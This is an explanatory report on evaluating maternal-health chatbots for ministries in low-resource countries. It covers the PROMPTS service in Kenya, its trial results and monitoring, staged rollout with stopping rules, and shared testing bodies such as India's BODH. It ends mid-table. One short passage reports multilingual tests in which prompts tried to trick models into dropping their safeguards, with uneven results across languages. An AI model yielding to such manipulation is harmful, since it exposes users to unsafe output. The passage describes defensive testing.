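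Software first assigns each message a category, such as bleeding, and a level of urgency. It flags about 7% of messages as urgent and sends them to a separate queue instead of the AI. There, a nurse can read the woman's earlier questions and phone her. The AI answers routine questions when its confidence is high enough and passes the rest to the helpdesk. It answers about 70% on its own, according to the Rockefeller Foundation.

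Eighteen nurses staff the helpdesk around the clock. If those percentages apply to 15,000 questions a day, the nurses receive about 4,500 of them, including roughly 1,050 urgent ones. Even if every nurse worked an eight-hour shift every day of the year, each would get a message about every two minutes and an urgent one about every eight. This is a rough estimate because the figures come from different dates, but a ministry that plans to expand such a service should budget for nurses as well as software.

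Accounts differ on whether staff answer messages at night. NPR describes nurses on duty at all hours. Jacaranda Health's *Faith's Story* says staff handled urgent messages during the day, while women who wrote at night got an automated reply. In that story, a woman bleeding in early pregnancy received a text that called bleeding a warning sign, and an ambulance service took her to hospital. The accounts may describe different periods. A buyer should ask what happens to a message about bleeding sent at 2 a.m., then send a test message at that hour.

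The sorting step matters most for safety, because no nurse sees an urgent message that the software treats as routine and answers itself. iAfrica reports that a newer sorting model was 17% more accurate than Jacaranda's earlier one at predicting high-risk conditions and cut the helpdesk's work by 12%. Neither figure measures how many urgent messages the software still misses. Javaid Iqbal Sofi, an AI policy researcher, told NPR that the first thing to find out is whether anyone would catch such a mistake, and how quickly.

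Jacaranda's co-director says in Fast Forward's *Sathy Rajasekharan is Transforming Maternal Healthcare With AI* that when a pregnant woman in Kenya writes "my baby is not playing", she means the baby has stopped moving in the womb, which can be an emergency. A model without local training often takes it as a question about a newborn's development. A test set would catch this mistake only if someone had thought to include the phrase, whereas a service that reads its users' messages will eventually come across it.

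### What the PROMPTS trials measured

PROMPTS has more trial evidence than most health chatbots. An early version went through a randomised trial with fewer than 1,000 women at three facilities in Kiambu County. *Sustainability of breastfeeding interventions to reduce child mortality rates* describes four groups: one got no messages, one got a checklist after birth, and two got the checklist plus messages about either postnatal care or family planning. The researchers measured whether women knew the danger signs and sought care.

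Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025) report a much larger trial in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*. They randomly assigned 40 health facilities in eight counties to offer PROMPTS or carry on as usual, and recruited 6,139 pregnant women in late 2021. Interviewers phoned the women late in pregnancy and again seven to eight weeks after birth.

| Outcome | Usual care | Offered PROMPTS |
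|---|---|---|
| Signs of labour a woman could list | 1.81 | 2.04 |
| Correct answers about danger signs in pregnancy | 67% | 71% |
| Correct answers about danger signs after birth | 68% | 68% |
| Reached the facility less than two hours before giving birth | 25% | 22% |

The gains from the PROMPTS messaging service were modest, and included slight improvements in routine care-seeking and newborn care. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of a Digital Health Platform on Maternal and Newborn Care* reports that the share of women who made the recommended number of postnatal visits rose by 17% in relative terms, at a cost of 74 US cents per woman enrolled. About 85% of women at PROMPTS facilities reported getting messages, compared with 9% elsewhere, so the effect on women who used the service was probably about a third larger than the average effect.

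The trial found no clear effect on whether women sought care for danger signs, the outcome most relevant to the claim that such services save lives. The estimate suggested a benefit, but chance could explain it. Women reported their own behaviour and knew whether they had the service. The trial was also too small to detect changes in health, and several of its authors worked for Jacaranda.

The trial also tested an older product. It ended in August 2022, before Jacaranda introduced its language model, and about 86% of questions got automated guidance from the earlier system. The trial therefore supports sending women reminders and giving them a helpdesk, but it does not show whether a language model's answers are safe or useful. Advocates of monitoring can fairly cite this in support, because when a product keeps changing, the results of even a good trial soon apply to a version that nobody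 uses.

### The Health Score

Jacaranda monitors the service with a combined measure called the PROMPTS Health Score. *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers* (Williams, 2026) lists its five parts, drawing on Jacaranda's own guide. The right-hand column gives examples of faults each part could reveal.

| Part of the score | Possible fault |
|---|---|
| Time to complete enrolment | Women get stuck at the consent messages |
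| Share of women who consent | Clinic staff explain the service badly |
| Share of outgoing messages that arrive | Wrong numbers or a network problem |
| Share of helpdesk messages resolved | Too few nurses for the questions coming in |
| Time to pass data between messaging, model and helpdesk | Overloaded servers |

The last measure, response time, exposed a serious fault in Ghana that no set of test questions would have revealed. Over one month, it rose from under two seconds to a peak of 45 seconds. The servers were receiving 1.5 to 2 times the work they could handle, but the usual outage alarms did not go off because nothing was offline. Staff found that about 5% of the 27,000 Ghanaian women on the service had no pregnancy status on record. The software kept retrying those records, about 1,350 in all, which slowed replies for everyone.

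In 2024 Jacaranda noticed that a few women had each sent more than 100 questions in six months. In the logs, these women were resending the same question because replies were slow. The model had low confidence in its answers, so the questions had been passed to busy nurses. A message count can therefore rise because a service is failing, and a ministry should read some of the conversations before treating a high count as a sign of success.

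Jacaranda then trained the model on more topics so that it could answer more questions itself, and replies became faster. This change would improve the Health Score whether the new answers were right or wrong, because none of the score's five parts measures correctness. *Trust but verify* (Keyes, 2025) divides monitoring at Stanford's hospitals into system integrity (whether the computers work), performance (whether the model's output is accurate) and impact (whether patients get better care). The Health Score mostly covers system integrity.

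Jacaranda also asks women after each reply whether it answered their question, tracks whether referrals succeed, and has its nurses audit the quality of answers. A ministry should ask to see the audit results for each language, because the audits come closest to measuring safety.

An audit needs to include a large sample of the messages that the software treated as routine. If nurses check 300 of them and find no missed emergencies, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. With about 14,000 routine messages a day, that would be 140 missed emergencies daily. If the nurses check 3,000 and find none, the upper limit falls to about 14 a day.

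### Services in India and Zimbabwe

The Indian pregnancy chatbot was introduced more gradually. The company Nivi already ran a WhatsApp service with scripted information in English, Hindi and Assamese, and it kept the questions that the script could not answer. Jha and colleagues removed identifying details from 781 of these questions and used them to test the new chatbot before launch. They were good test questions because they came from the same women the chatbot would serve and covered gaps in the old service. Clinical and public-health experts from the partner organisations helped set the criteria. The tests exposed the missed emergencies in Hindi and Assamese and the English-only emergency replies before the randomised pilot. However, the live version used a different model from the one in the main tests, so those tests are weaker evidence about it.

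ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit, runs mMitra, which gives mothers health information through recorded phone calls. The program uses AI to help health workers decide which women who may stop listening should get a personal call, not to write advice. If the AI's recommendations are poor, a woman misses a helpful call but does not receive wrong treatment advice, so a ministry can reasonably ask for less testing before launch than it would for an AI that gives such advice.

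*Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024) goes beyond counting calls and surveys what mothers knew and did. The survey covered whether women breastfed, whether they had asked at a check-up if the baby was developing normally, and whether they discussed the calls with their families. For one question, on what they took or did for their health after giving birth, women received 0.25 points each for iron pills, calcium tablets and vitamins, and 0.083 for traditional food or keeping the ears and feet warm. A ministry could copy this approach cheaply, but women may give the answers they think the caller wants, and a higher score does not prove better health.

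DawaMom, a WhatsApp chatbot used in Zimbabwe, shows how little evidence a buyer may have. The Zambian start-up DawaHealth developed it in 2024. In allAfrica's *AI Midwife Seeks to Fill Gaps in Zimbabwe's Maternal Health Care* (2026), the chief executive says that every answer comes from a database of health ministry guidelines, WHO recommendations and similar sources. More than 25 health workers translated and checked this material in Shona, Ndebele and Tonga. Over 30 women helped build a set of sentences that mix English and Shona, which is more attention to real speech than many products get.

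The Zanzibar assistant's faults showed, however, that checking the source documents does not ensure that the answers are correct. The article gives no error rate for DawaMom and describes no trial or faults. It reports over 20,000 users in October 2026 and a target of 50,000 by the end of the year. A ministry considering the product would need to ask how many answers clinicians had reviewed, how many of those were dangerous, and what result would make the company postpone its target.

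Some of this information may become easier to get. Endless Health and The Agency Fund are working with ten organisations, including ARMMAN and Jacaranda, to document how they test their models. They hope this will show whether two products' results differ because of the products themselves or only because of how they were tested.

### Four stages and their stopping rules

In a staged purchase, the ministry loosens its restrictions on a product only after the product has met a standard set in advance. NHS England's *Planning and implementing real-world AI evaluations* describes an official precedent, an AI award programme that separated a product's first use with real patients from its later use at several sites. Independent teams evaluated 13 products at the later stage to inform national and local buying decisions. A poorer ministry could do this on a smaller scale and still keep the evaluators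 independent of the people who run the product.

The limits in this table are invented examples for a pregnancy chatbot. Each ministry would have to set its own.

| Stage | Who sees the chatbot's answers | Stop or go back if |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Evaluators only; nurses answer women as usual | It misses more than 3 of 300 emergencies that nurses recognised |
| Supervised use | A nurse, who approves or corrects each reply | Nurses correct dangerous advice in more than 1 reply in 200 |
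| Limited release | Women at a few clinics | More than 5% of urgent messages wait over ten minutes for a nurse |
| Expansion | Women at more clinics, added in groups | Any language or district fails a limit from an earlier stage |

During **silent running**, the chatbot receives real messages and drafts replies, but no patient sees them. This is the best stage for finding missed emergencies because nurses still read every message, including those the chatbot would have treated as routine. If 7% of messages are urgent, collecting 300 urgent ones takes about 4,300 messages, or about three weeks for a service that gets 200 a day. Silent running can't show how a woman would respond to a reply, and it requires an existing helpdesk. A ministry without one could use recorded consultations, as the planned Rwandan study of 800 visits does.

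**Supervised use.** PROMPTS went through a period of supervised use, when staff reviewed each suggested reply before sending it, according to the vaccine alliance Gavi. Staff corrections are valuable because they record what the product gets wrong. But a nurse who has approved a hundred good drafts may stop reading them carefully. The ministry can check for this by mixing in a few drafts with known mistakes, which the software blocks from being sent even if the nurse approves them.

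**Limited release.** The chatbot now replies directly to women at a few clinics, and nurses take over urgent cases. The ministry should cap the number of users so the nurses can keep up. It should also review a random sample of conversations each week and find out whether the women the chatbot referred reached a clinic.

**Expansion.** Each new language or country should start again at silent running, even when the software is the same. Jacaranda's technology director told NPR that anyone who gave Kenyans nutrition advice meant for Nigerians would "get laughed out of the room". A major model update should also go back to silent running, which is quick once the ministry has saved old messages and the nurses' decisions on them.

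A stopping rule can also be too sensitive. Suppose the ministry accepts dangerous advice in 1% of replies, reviews 100 replies a week and stops the chatbot if it finds three dangerous ones. A chatbot exactly at the accepted rate has about an 8% chance of triggering the rule in any week, and an 88% chance of doing so at least once in six months. Officials who see false alarms that often will start to ignore them. But the rule is good at catching a much worse chatbot. One that gives dangerous advice in 5% of replies has an 88% chance of triggering it in the first week.

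A two-step rule works better. After three dangerous replies, the ministry would halt any expansion and have several hundred more replies reviewed within days. It would stop the chatbot if the larger sample confirmed the problem. If even one reply may have contributed to a death, the ministry should suspend automated answers on that topic at once. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) treats monitoring as a basis for governance decisions, including which systems to update. By that standard, a measure is of little use unless the ministry has already decided what to do if it worsens and who has the power to act.

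### Pilots that nobody stops

Critics reply that such rules are hard to enforce once a pilot is running. After a year, women rely on the service, clinics have changed their routines, a minister has given a speech about it, and the donor wants to report success. The person who has to stop the service is often the one who introduced it. An article on ICTworks, a website about technology in development, argues that "people are dying" has become an excuse to expand tools that have not proved themselves. The same article says that refusing to use AI in poor countries has an ethical downside, so this criticism comes from someone sympathetic to adoption.

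PROMPTS gives the critics some support. Jacaranda Health's *2 million mothers* describes the service's growth from three facilities to more than 1,110. It had already enrolled over 750,000 women when the large trial began, so a bad result would have arrived very late. Mulago Foundation's *Jacaranda Health* estimates that it now reaches about 40% of pregnant women in Kenya, where Jacaranda still largely runs it. A government could hardly switch it off at short notice without leaving many women with nobody to ask. Both faults that Jacaranda describes were repaired while the service continued. That was sensible, but it doesn't show that anyone would stop the service if a repair failed.

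The best reply is to make stopping the default. If a purchase ends after six months unless an official outside the project signs a renewal, those who want to continue have to justify it. The ministry can also keep the older service running in the background. If a pregnancy chatbot failed, the ministry could then return to scripted messages and a nurse helpline, and women would lose only part of the service. Publishing the limits before launch also helps, because a minister who ignores them has to explain why. A determined minister could still override these measures, but could also override a bad trial result.

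Expanding in stages can also produce the comparison that advocates of trials want. Few ministries can introduce a product everywhere at once, so some clinics have to wait. If the ministry chooses the order by lottery, the waiting clinics serve as a fair comparison group at little extra cost. Vatsa and colleagues did something similar, choosing their 40 facilities from counties where Jacaranda already planned to expand, but a ministry should do this with the first few dozen clinics, while it can still stop the expansion.

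### Patients who do not come back

A harder problem for monitoring is that patients harmed by a product may disappear from its data. A pregnant woman who gets a reassuring reply about a severe headache, and then has a seizure at home, will probably not answer the next survey. The usage records show only that she stopped writing, as they would if she had changed her phone number or had a healthy baby and lost interest.

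Missing follow-up responses can distort results badly. Suppose a chatbot advises 1,000 women with possible danger signs, 600 of them answer a follow-up message, and 12 report a serious complication. The complication rate appears to be 2%. If 10% of the 400 women who didn't answer also had a complication, the true rate is 5.2%, and the follow-up missed 40 of the 52 cases. Satisfaction scores have the same flaw. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), an online handbook, warns that a tool can perform below its tested standard for a long time before a visible failure leads someone to shut it off.

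About 700,000 women use PROMPTS each year, so a harm too rare for a trial like Penda's to detect could still occur many times a year among them. Rare harms are therefore easier to detect in a large service than in a trial, but only if someone is identifying the cases.

Advocates of monitoring reply that a ministry can follow up with women who stop writing to the service. It could choose a random sample of them, particularly those who had mentioned a danger sign, and phone them or send a community health worker. The PROMPTS trial shows that this is feasible. Its interviewers reached 90% of eligible women seven to eight weeks after birth, whether or not they had used the service, and offered each woman phone credit worth a little under a dollar per survey. They also let women who had lost a baby decline the interview or answer a shorter one. This was decent, but it means that even careful follow-up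 collects the least information about some of the worst outcomes.

For deaths and emergencies, the ministry needs records that don't depend on the woman or the seller. It already receives reports of maternal deaths from hospitals and districts. Staff who review a death could check whether the woman had used the chatbot, what she asked and what it replied. The seller would have to keep the messages long enough for these reviews and let reviewers see them, and women would have to agree to this when they enrol. A single review rarely proves that a reply caused a death, but several deaths after the same kind of reply would be a good reason to stop.

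## The case for sharing the testing between institutions and countries

Local question tests, trials and audits of live services all need clinicians to grade answers, people who can handle data and someone to negotiate with the seller. Many ministries have few such people and little money to hire more. Companies offer much the same products in many countries. Supporters of shared testing therefore argue that one competent body should test each product and pass the results to every ministry considering it.

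Sharing the testing could save ministries a lot of money. Suppose a thorough test of a chatbot costs $100,000 for software, legal work and trained graders, plus $10,000 for each country's own questions. Ten ministries working alone would spend $1.1 million in total. If they shared the $100,000 portion, they would spend $200,000, or $20,000 each. Countries with a common language could also use the same bank of private questions. People speak Hausa in Nigeria and Niger, for example, and Swahili in Kenya, Tanzania and several of their neighbours.

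The bargaining power that ministries gain by sharing tests may matter more than the money they save. A large company can ignore a small ministry that asks for a test connection, advance notice of updates and the right to publish a bad result, but it would find it harder to refuse a body that tests for ten buyers. That body could also keep its staff between purchases and retest a product within days of an update, while a ministry that hired consultants for one test would have to start again. It might also notice patterns that no single country would see. If six ministries each hear of one case in which a chatbot reassured a woman who was bleeding, each may put it down to bad luck, but a shared body that received all six reports would investigate.

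### How BODH tests a model

India has built a national platform of this kind, the Benchmarking Open Data Platform for Health AI (BODH). It comes from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kanpur, a public engineering university, and the National Health Authority (NHA), which runs the government's health insurance scheme and digital health programme. BioSpectrum India's *National Health Authority and IIT Kanpur sign MoU to revolutionise AI* describes their 2024 agreement, under which IIT Kanpur builds the platform and the NHA then operates and governs it. The health minister launched BODH in New Delhi on 17 February 2026, according to KCDH-A's *A National Strategy Takes Shape* (2026).

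BODH uses federated evaluation, in which a model runs where the patient data are already stored and only the results leave the institution.

1. **Data.** Hospitals and other institutions keep their own patient records. IndiaMedToday's *Union Health Minister launches SAHI and BODH to anchor safe AI use* (2026) reports that they will receive incentives for contributing.
2. **Submission.** A developer sends its algorithm to the platform and gets no direct access to individual patients' records.
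3. **Scoring.** The platform runs the model on the protected data and measures performance, robustness, bias and generalisability. Roughly, these cover how often the model is right, whether it copes with poor inputs, whether it does worse for some groups, and whether it works in hospitals that supplied none of its training data.
4. **Results.** The NHA's chief executive, Sunil Kumar Barnwal, said in May that the results would help policymakers, health providers and citizens judge whether a tool suits Indian conditions, according to Rediff's *How India Is Leading The Way In Health AI Benchmarking* (2026). It is unclear whether a developer can withdraw a model after a poor score.

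The platform had a pilot run in January 2026, at a competition that drew 374 registrations. IIT Kanpur (2026) reports that entrants built models to estimate bone age, detect cataracts and detect diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage from diabetes. The organisers scored the models against "Golden Datasets". AI Spectrum India's *Federated Intelligence Hackathon advances privacy preserving health AI* (2026) reports that every model went through the federated platform. By then the NHA had installed the platform, and the Indian Council of Medical Research was preparing to use it. But in May the NHA still described the benchmarking work as under development, so BODH looks more like a pilot than a service that Indian states can order tests from.

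Accounts differ on where the test data are kept. Vota (2026), in *SAHI*, describes a "centralized repository", whereas the NHA describes data that stay at their source and move only with a patient's consent. Millennium Post's *Health Minister JP Nadda launches BODH AI at India AI Impact Summit* may explain the difference, since it mentions both central private test sets and training on data that developers never see. A central set allows every model to be tested on the same data, but it can become outdated and may come from a few well-equipped hospitals. Testing at each hospital covers more kinds of patient, but only if all the hospitals have labelled their cases carefully. The consent rule may also introduce bias, because people who have digital records and agree to share them may differ from the patients of a rural clinic.

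Repeated attempts can inflate a company's score even if no test cases leak. Suppose a company enters 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, in a test of 400 images. If their errors are unrelated, the top score will be about 84%, and the company can advertise it even though that version is no better than the others. Ang reports in *India to harness ABDM data to develop public AI* that IIT Kanpur planned a database with protection against this kind of "statistical dredging". A shared tester can also limit how often each company submits a model, and publish every score instead of only the best.

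### Why chatbots are harder to test this way

The three pilot tasks have short answers that a computer can check. A clinician, or an automated grader that clinicians have checked, must grade a chatbot's reply to a pregnant woman with a severe headache. BODH's known results are all for imaging, and its published descriptions include no method for grading free text.

The NHA also wants benchmarking to improve the AI that handles insurance claims. Its scheme processes nearly 40,000 claims a day. At an NHA competition in May, finalists presented tools that classify documents, check claims against radiology images and detect forged records. These tasks are also fairly easy to mark. A state buying an eye-screening tool could therefore learn a good deal from a BODH score, but BODH does not yet appear to offer anything comparable for a pregnancy chatbot.

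Free text is not the only obstacle to federated evaluation. The model must also run where the data is held, but the developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini normally keep those models on their own servers or those of large cloud companies. A hospital therefore has to send a real patient's message outside its own systems to test one of these models on it. IIT Kanpur's *UP Digital Health Stack* aims to make it possible to test private models on private data with almost no disclosure on either side. That would be valuable, but it is much easier with a small imaging model that fits on a hospital's computer.

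A simpler way to test most chatbots is to have health workers write test cases, as they did in Rwanda and Kenya. Cases with no identifiable patient can go to any server. A shared tester for chatbots might therefore need a large private question bank and a pool of clinical graders more than it needs a federated platform. Federated testing would still be useful for small open models, which a helpline could run on its own stored messages.

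India has a second platform that covers language but is not specific to health. AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, and the company Josh Talks AI launched Voice of India in August. According to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026), the platform will test speech systems and language models on Indian languages, accents and dialects, and for safety and cultural fit. A health ministry could use it to check whether a product understands a Telugu speaker, but would have to check separately whether the medical advice was right.

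### The strategy behind BODH

The minister launched BODH together with a national strategy, the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare for India (SAHI)* (2026). Several of its 32 recommendations are directly relevant to buyers. SAHI recommends that officials classify each tool by how likely it is to cause harm and demand stronger evidence for the riskier ones. It also recommends that India develop standard evaluation frameworks covering safety, fairness, usability, relevance and accuracy, and that every pilot have criteria for expanding, changing or ending it.

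SAHI also applies the argument for shared testing to India's states. They are responsible for health and differ greatly in size and expertise, and the strategy calls for the national and state governments to coordinate to reduce duplication and support smaller states. But the strategy is only guidance, described as "recommendatory" in the Press Information Bureau's *Trust, Diversity and Inclusion* (2026), so a state can buy a product that has not been tested on BODH.

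Vota admires the decision to launch a testing platform alongside the strategy, which governments seldom do, but notes that SAHI has no budget, no timeline and no measures for holding anyone accountable. Vota also warns that BODH's usefulness will depend on how representative and current its data are. Both criticisms seem fair. A ministry that wanted to copy India would need to know what the platform costs to run and who pays the hospitals.

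Much of India's health AI was in use before BODH launched. The national telemedicine service, eSanjeevani, began using AI-generated lists of possible diagnoses in April 2023, nearly three years earlier, and has since used them in more than 282 million consultations. A shared tester that examined only new products would not test the ones most widely used.

### The global benchmarking challenge

An international version of the idea predates BODH. In 2018 WHO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) set up a group to standardise the assessment of health AI. Its founding paper, *Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2018), proposed that developers train their models on public data and any private data they had, and that the organisers score the models on test cases kept secret from all developers. The group closed in September 2023, and the Global Initiative on AI for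 Health took over its work, according to ITU's *Focus Group on "Artificial Intelligence for Health"*.

The Global Initiative now has a "benchmarking challenge" that uses the same federated approach as BODH. According to a WHO release carried by WebWire in December 2026, the challenge is exploring how to evaluate models on real patient data without moving sensitive information outside the participating institutions. Working groups made it one of the priorities for 2026–2027 at a meeting in Hangzhou, China, in September. At the same meeting, health officials from ten countries, including Ghana, Laos and Zambia, named locally validated AI as one of their shared needs.

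If the challenge works, it could let hospitals in Ghana, Laos and Zambia run the same version of a model under one protocol, which a national platform cannot do. Any difference between their results would show how well a result from one country applies in another. But the release names no tasks, hospitals or products, and eight years after the 2018 proposal the work is still exploratory. A ministry could volunteer a hospital as a site without postponing its own test.

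### Safety institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI, and in November 2024 they formed an international network. In December 2025 the network dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government announced the change, and its new role as coordinator, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met in Seoul in 2026.

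Kenya has belonged to the AI safety network since its launch, when it was the only African member, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. Philip Thigo, the country's technology envoy, represented it at the launch.

The network's joint tests are more relevant to health ministries than its name suggests. In 2025, Singapore led members including Kenya in testing two open models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into dropping its safeguards. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the automated graders also varied in reliability. These results give anyone buying a Swahili chatbot another reason to distrust a safety report based on tests in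 English. However, none of the five topics covered whether medical advice was correct.

KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* lists the network's founding priorities as the risks of synthetic content, the testing of foundation models and risk assessment for advanced AI, none of which is specific to clinical care. More recently, the members have agreed on good practice for automated evaluations. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* describes this as a list of key practices and open questions. A ministry can borrow from that list, but it should not assume that any member has tested the product it is being offered. It should ask to see a report on that product and version.

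The same caution applies to newer bodies. India, which is not among the network's ten members, announced its own AI Safety Institute in 2025, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has planned a regional safety network. Either could become a good partner for language and security tests, but a general mandate for AI safety does not mean they will have clinical staff, such as midwives who can grade an answer about bleeding.

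Africa has several organisations that could grow into a shared tester. In May 2026, 155 people from government, universities and companies launched a Kenyan community of practice on AI in health, according to HELINA's *Kenya Launches National Community of Practice to Drive Responsible AI in Healthcare* (2026). It is a forum for collaboration rather than a laboratory. Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology has joined a UN-supported network that builds AI skills (JKUAT, 2026). WHO has been discussing a health partnership with Ethiopia's AI institute, but they had signed nothing as of October, according to Whitehead's *WHO Explores AI-for-Health Partnership With Ethiopia’s AI Institute* (2026). A ministry that needs African-language graders this year is probably more likely to find them at a national university than through any of these.

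### Relying on another regulator's assessment

When regulating medicines, a poor country can use someone else's testing and still make its own decision, a practice regulators call reliance. WHO's prequalification programme reviews a manufacturer's data and inspects its factories. A national regulator that takes part in WHO's collaborative procedure can read the full assessment in confidence, and it aims to decide within 90 days whether to register the medicine. It can still refuse, and before relying on the assessment it must confirm that the medicine on offer is the same one WHO assessed, with the same formula and place of manufacture.

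WHO is extending a similar system to medical devices. In July 2026 it published an interim list of 12 device regulators (Eglovitch, 2026, *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators*). These regulators have transitional status and may become fully listed after an evaluation. Other countries can then refer to their reviews when approving a device.

Reliance suits tablets better than chatbots because a tablet contains the same ingredients in Lusaka as in London and generally acts on the body in the same way, while a chatbot's advice varies much more. A health ministry could apply the sameness rule to AI, but it would have to match more things: model version, instructions, reference documents, filters and language. If a London hospital tested a product in English with British guidelines, a version that used Zambian guidelines and took questions in Bemba would count as a different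 product under the rule.

Ministries will often have no foreign assessment to rely on. Regulators often decide that a health chatbot is not a medical device, as Kenya's did with the tool at Penda Health, and such products may reach the market without anyone reviewing them. Reliance is most likely to help with imaging software and other tools that several regulators clearly treat as devices.

HealthAI, an organisation that helps governments regulate health AI, runs a network through which regulators can share knowledge. Its members include the United Kingdom, Singapore, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Peru, Zambia, Vietnam and the Philippines. Of these, only the United Kingdom and Singapore also belong to the safety network. Zambia was the first African member of HealthAI's network, according to iAfrica. HealthAI's *What is the GRN?* describes training, technical advice and an early-warning system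 through which members report harm. Members can also consult a shared directory of AI tools that national regulators have registered, according to HealthAI's *Global Regulatory Network*.

The early-warning system may be the most valuable of these services. If nurses in the Philippines found that an update had made a product miss emergencies, Zambia could check its own copy that week. The directory needs more careful reading, because an entry shows only that a regulator somewhere registered a tool, not how well it works for a Zambian nurse. HealthAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes 2026 as the year the organisation moves from building the network to strengthening regulators' skills. HealthAI does not take over a member's testing.

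### When a result does not travel

The main objection to shared testing is that a result from one place may not hold in another. Ashoka University's *When AI that Works in Delhi Fails in Sonipat* illustrates this with two cities less than two hours' drive apart. If results can fail to transfer over that distance, a ministry in Malawi has good reason to be wary of a score from Bengaluru. The paper recommends asking for whom a tool works, where and under what conditions, and who decided that it works.

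An overall average can hide a model's poor performance at small sites. Suppose four large hospitals contribute 1,000 cases each to a federated test, and a small rural hospital contributes 200. If the model is right in 95% of cases at the large hospitals and 70% at the rural one, its overall score is 93.8%. Most ministries in low-resource countries have more small rural facilities than large hospitals, so they need to see the rural score separately.

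Differences in how common diseases are can also mislead a buyer, but these are easier to correct for. A product that answers 60% of malaria questions and 92% of all others correctly would score about 90% in a country where malaria makes up 5% of questions, but about 79% where it makes up 40%. If the tester publishes results for each disease, rather than only a total, a ministry can work out its own figure in minutes. This correction assumes that the product handles malaria equally well in both countries, which may be false if their guidelines differ.

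A small local test can check that assumption. Regulators of medicines sometimes ask for a "bridging" study, a limited trial that checks whether foreign results apply to the local population, and a ministry could do the same with 100 of its own questions. Suppose the shared report found dangerous advice in 3% of answers. The ministry could decide in advance to reject the shared result if it finds seven or more dangerous answers in its 100. If the local rate is also 3%, it will wrongly reject the result only about 3% of the time. If the local rate is 10%, it will correctly reject the result about 88% of the time. This test is far cheaper than a full one and will usually detect all but fairly small differences.

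A shared tester may also claim too much for its results. Nisheeth Srivastava, who led BODH's development, expects it to replace randomised trials as the default third-party audit of health AI, according to Millennium Post. A large test on stored images may largely establish the accuracy of an imaging model whose output a specialist can confirm. But stored records cannot show whether patients will recover or whether staff will follow the model's advice. Clinicians at Penda often did not follow it.

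### Who the tester answers to

Ministries that share a tester also share its conflicts of interest. EY's *Reimagining healthcare through AI powered claims adjudication* describes how the NHA, which will govern BODH, uses AI, including large language models, to assess insurance claims. Barnwal heads the NHA and also chaired the committee that wrote SAHI. If the NHA's own tools go through BODH, the NHA will be overseeing their evaluation, though none of this shows that BODH's scores are biased.

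A national host may also want its country's companies to do well. One of SAHI's aims is to make India a leader in health AI, and one of its seven principles is that "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint", other things being equal. A foreign ministry should take this into account when choosing between an Indian product and a Kenyan one. It should consider donors' interests just as carefully. The Gates Foundation supported the drafting of SAHI and pays for trials of clinical tools elsewhere, so a shared tester that relied on the foundation's money might be reluctant to fail a product from another programme it funds.

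A shared tester that relied on sellers' fees would have a reason to be lenient, just as an auditor paid by the seller would. Buyers could remove much of this pressure by paying into a common fund and having companies pay a fixed fee that the tester keeps whatever the result. The contributing ministries should also be able to see every result, including those for products that a company later withdrew.

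Federated evaluation makes results harder for outsiders to check. If patient records never leave the hospital, an outsider cannot look at the cases a model got wrong or judge whether the hospital's labels were right. The privacy protection is worth having, but it means buyers have to trust the hospital. One remedy is to have a second institution repeat part of the test on its own patient records. Another is to add invented cases and publish the model's full answers to them. Two nurses in the buying country could regrade 50 of those answers in a day, and would soon notice if the official scores were too generous.

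### What to share and what to keep

One body can assess the company and the underlying model once for every buyer, since these are the same for all of them. Each buyer still has to do its own checks on anything that depends on its patients, staff or national rules.

| Part of the work | Shared tester | Each ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Rubrics, software, training for graders | Own clinicians grade a sample |
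| Safety tests | Privacy leaks, resistance to manipulation, common emergencies in shared languages | Local expressions for danger signs, local referral routes |
| Access | Test connection, notice of updates, right to publish | Contract terms and the version to buy |
| Results | Full answers, with scores by disease, language and version | The number of dangerous answers it will accept |
| After purchase | Warnings about faults found elsewhere | Follow-up of patients and the power to stop |

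Sharing the testing method is the easiest first step, because it requires no patient data and no agreement about which products are good. The Health AI Benchmarking Initiative, a joint project of Endless Health and The Agency Fund, also aims to produce clearer standards for quality and safety. The participating organisations have their own products at stake, so ministries should help write those standards before adopting them.

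Sharing access terms would probably bring the largest gain. Ten ministries could publish the same one-page list of conditions for any seller, such as a test connection to the full product and 30 days' notice of a model change, without creating a new institution. This would also help the ministry with the least bargaining power, since a company that had accepted the terms in Kenya would find it hard to justify refusing them in Malawi.

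Two neighbouring countries could start even smaller. The health ministries of Kenya and Tanzania, for example, could each write 200 private questions in Swahili and test any chatbot offered to both ministries on all 400. Each ministry's nurses would grade the answers to its own questions under its own guidelines, and the ministries would exchange the full results. They would need to agree beforehand that either could show the other a bad result without the seller's permission, and that a pass in one country would not count as a pass in the other.

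## Do good test answers lead to good use?

In Rwanda and Kenya, models wrote better answers than clinicians. At Penda Health, a tool that gave good advice did not clearly improve patients' health. People who trust question-and-answer tests and people who demand trials mostly accept both results, but they disagree about how well a ministry can predict patients' outcomes from the quality of a model's answers.

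### From a correct answer to a patient

A patient benefits only if all four steps in this table succeed. The rates are invented, and each applies only to patients for whom the previous step succeeded.

| Step | Rate | Patients left out of 1,000 | How a ministry can measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks the right question, with the facts that matter | 0.80 | 800 | User test |
| The answer is correct | 0.95 | 760 | Question test |
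| The user reads and follows it | 0.60 | 456 | User test |
| The medicine or referral is available | 0.70 | 319 | Stock and referral records |

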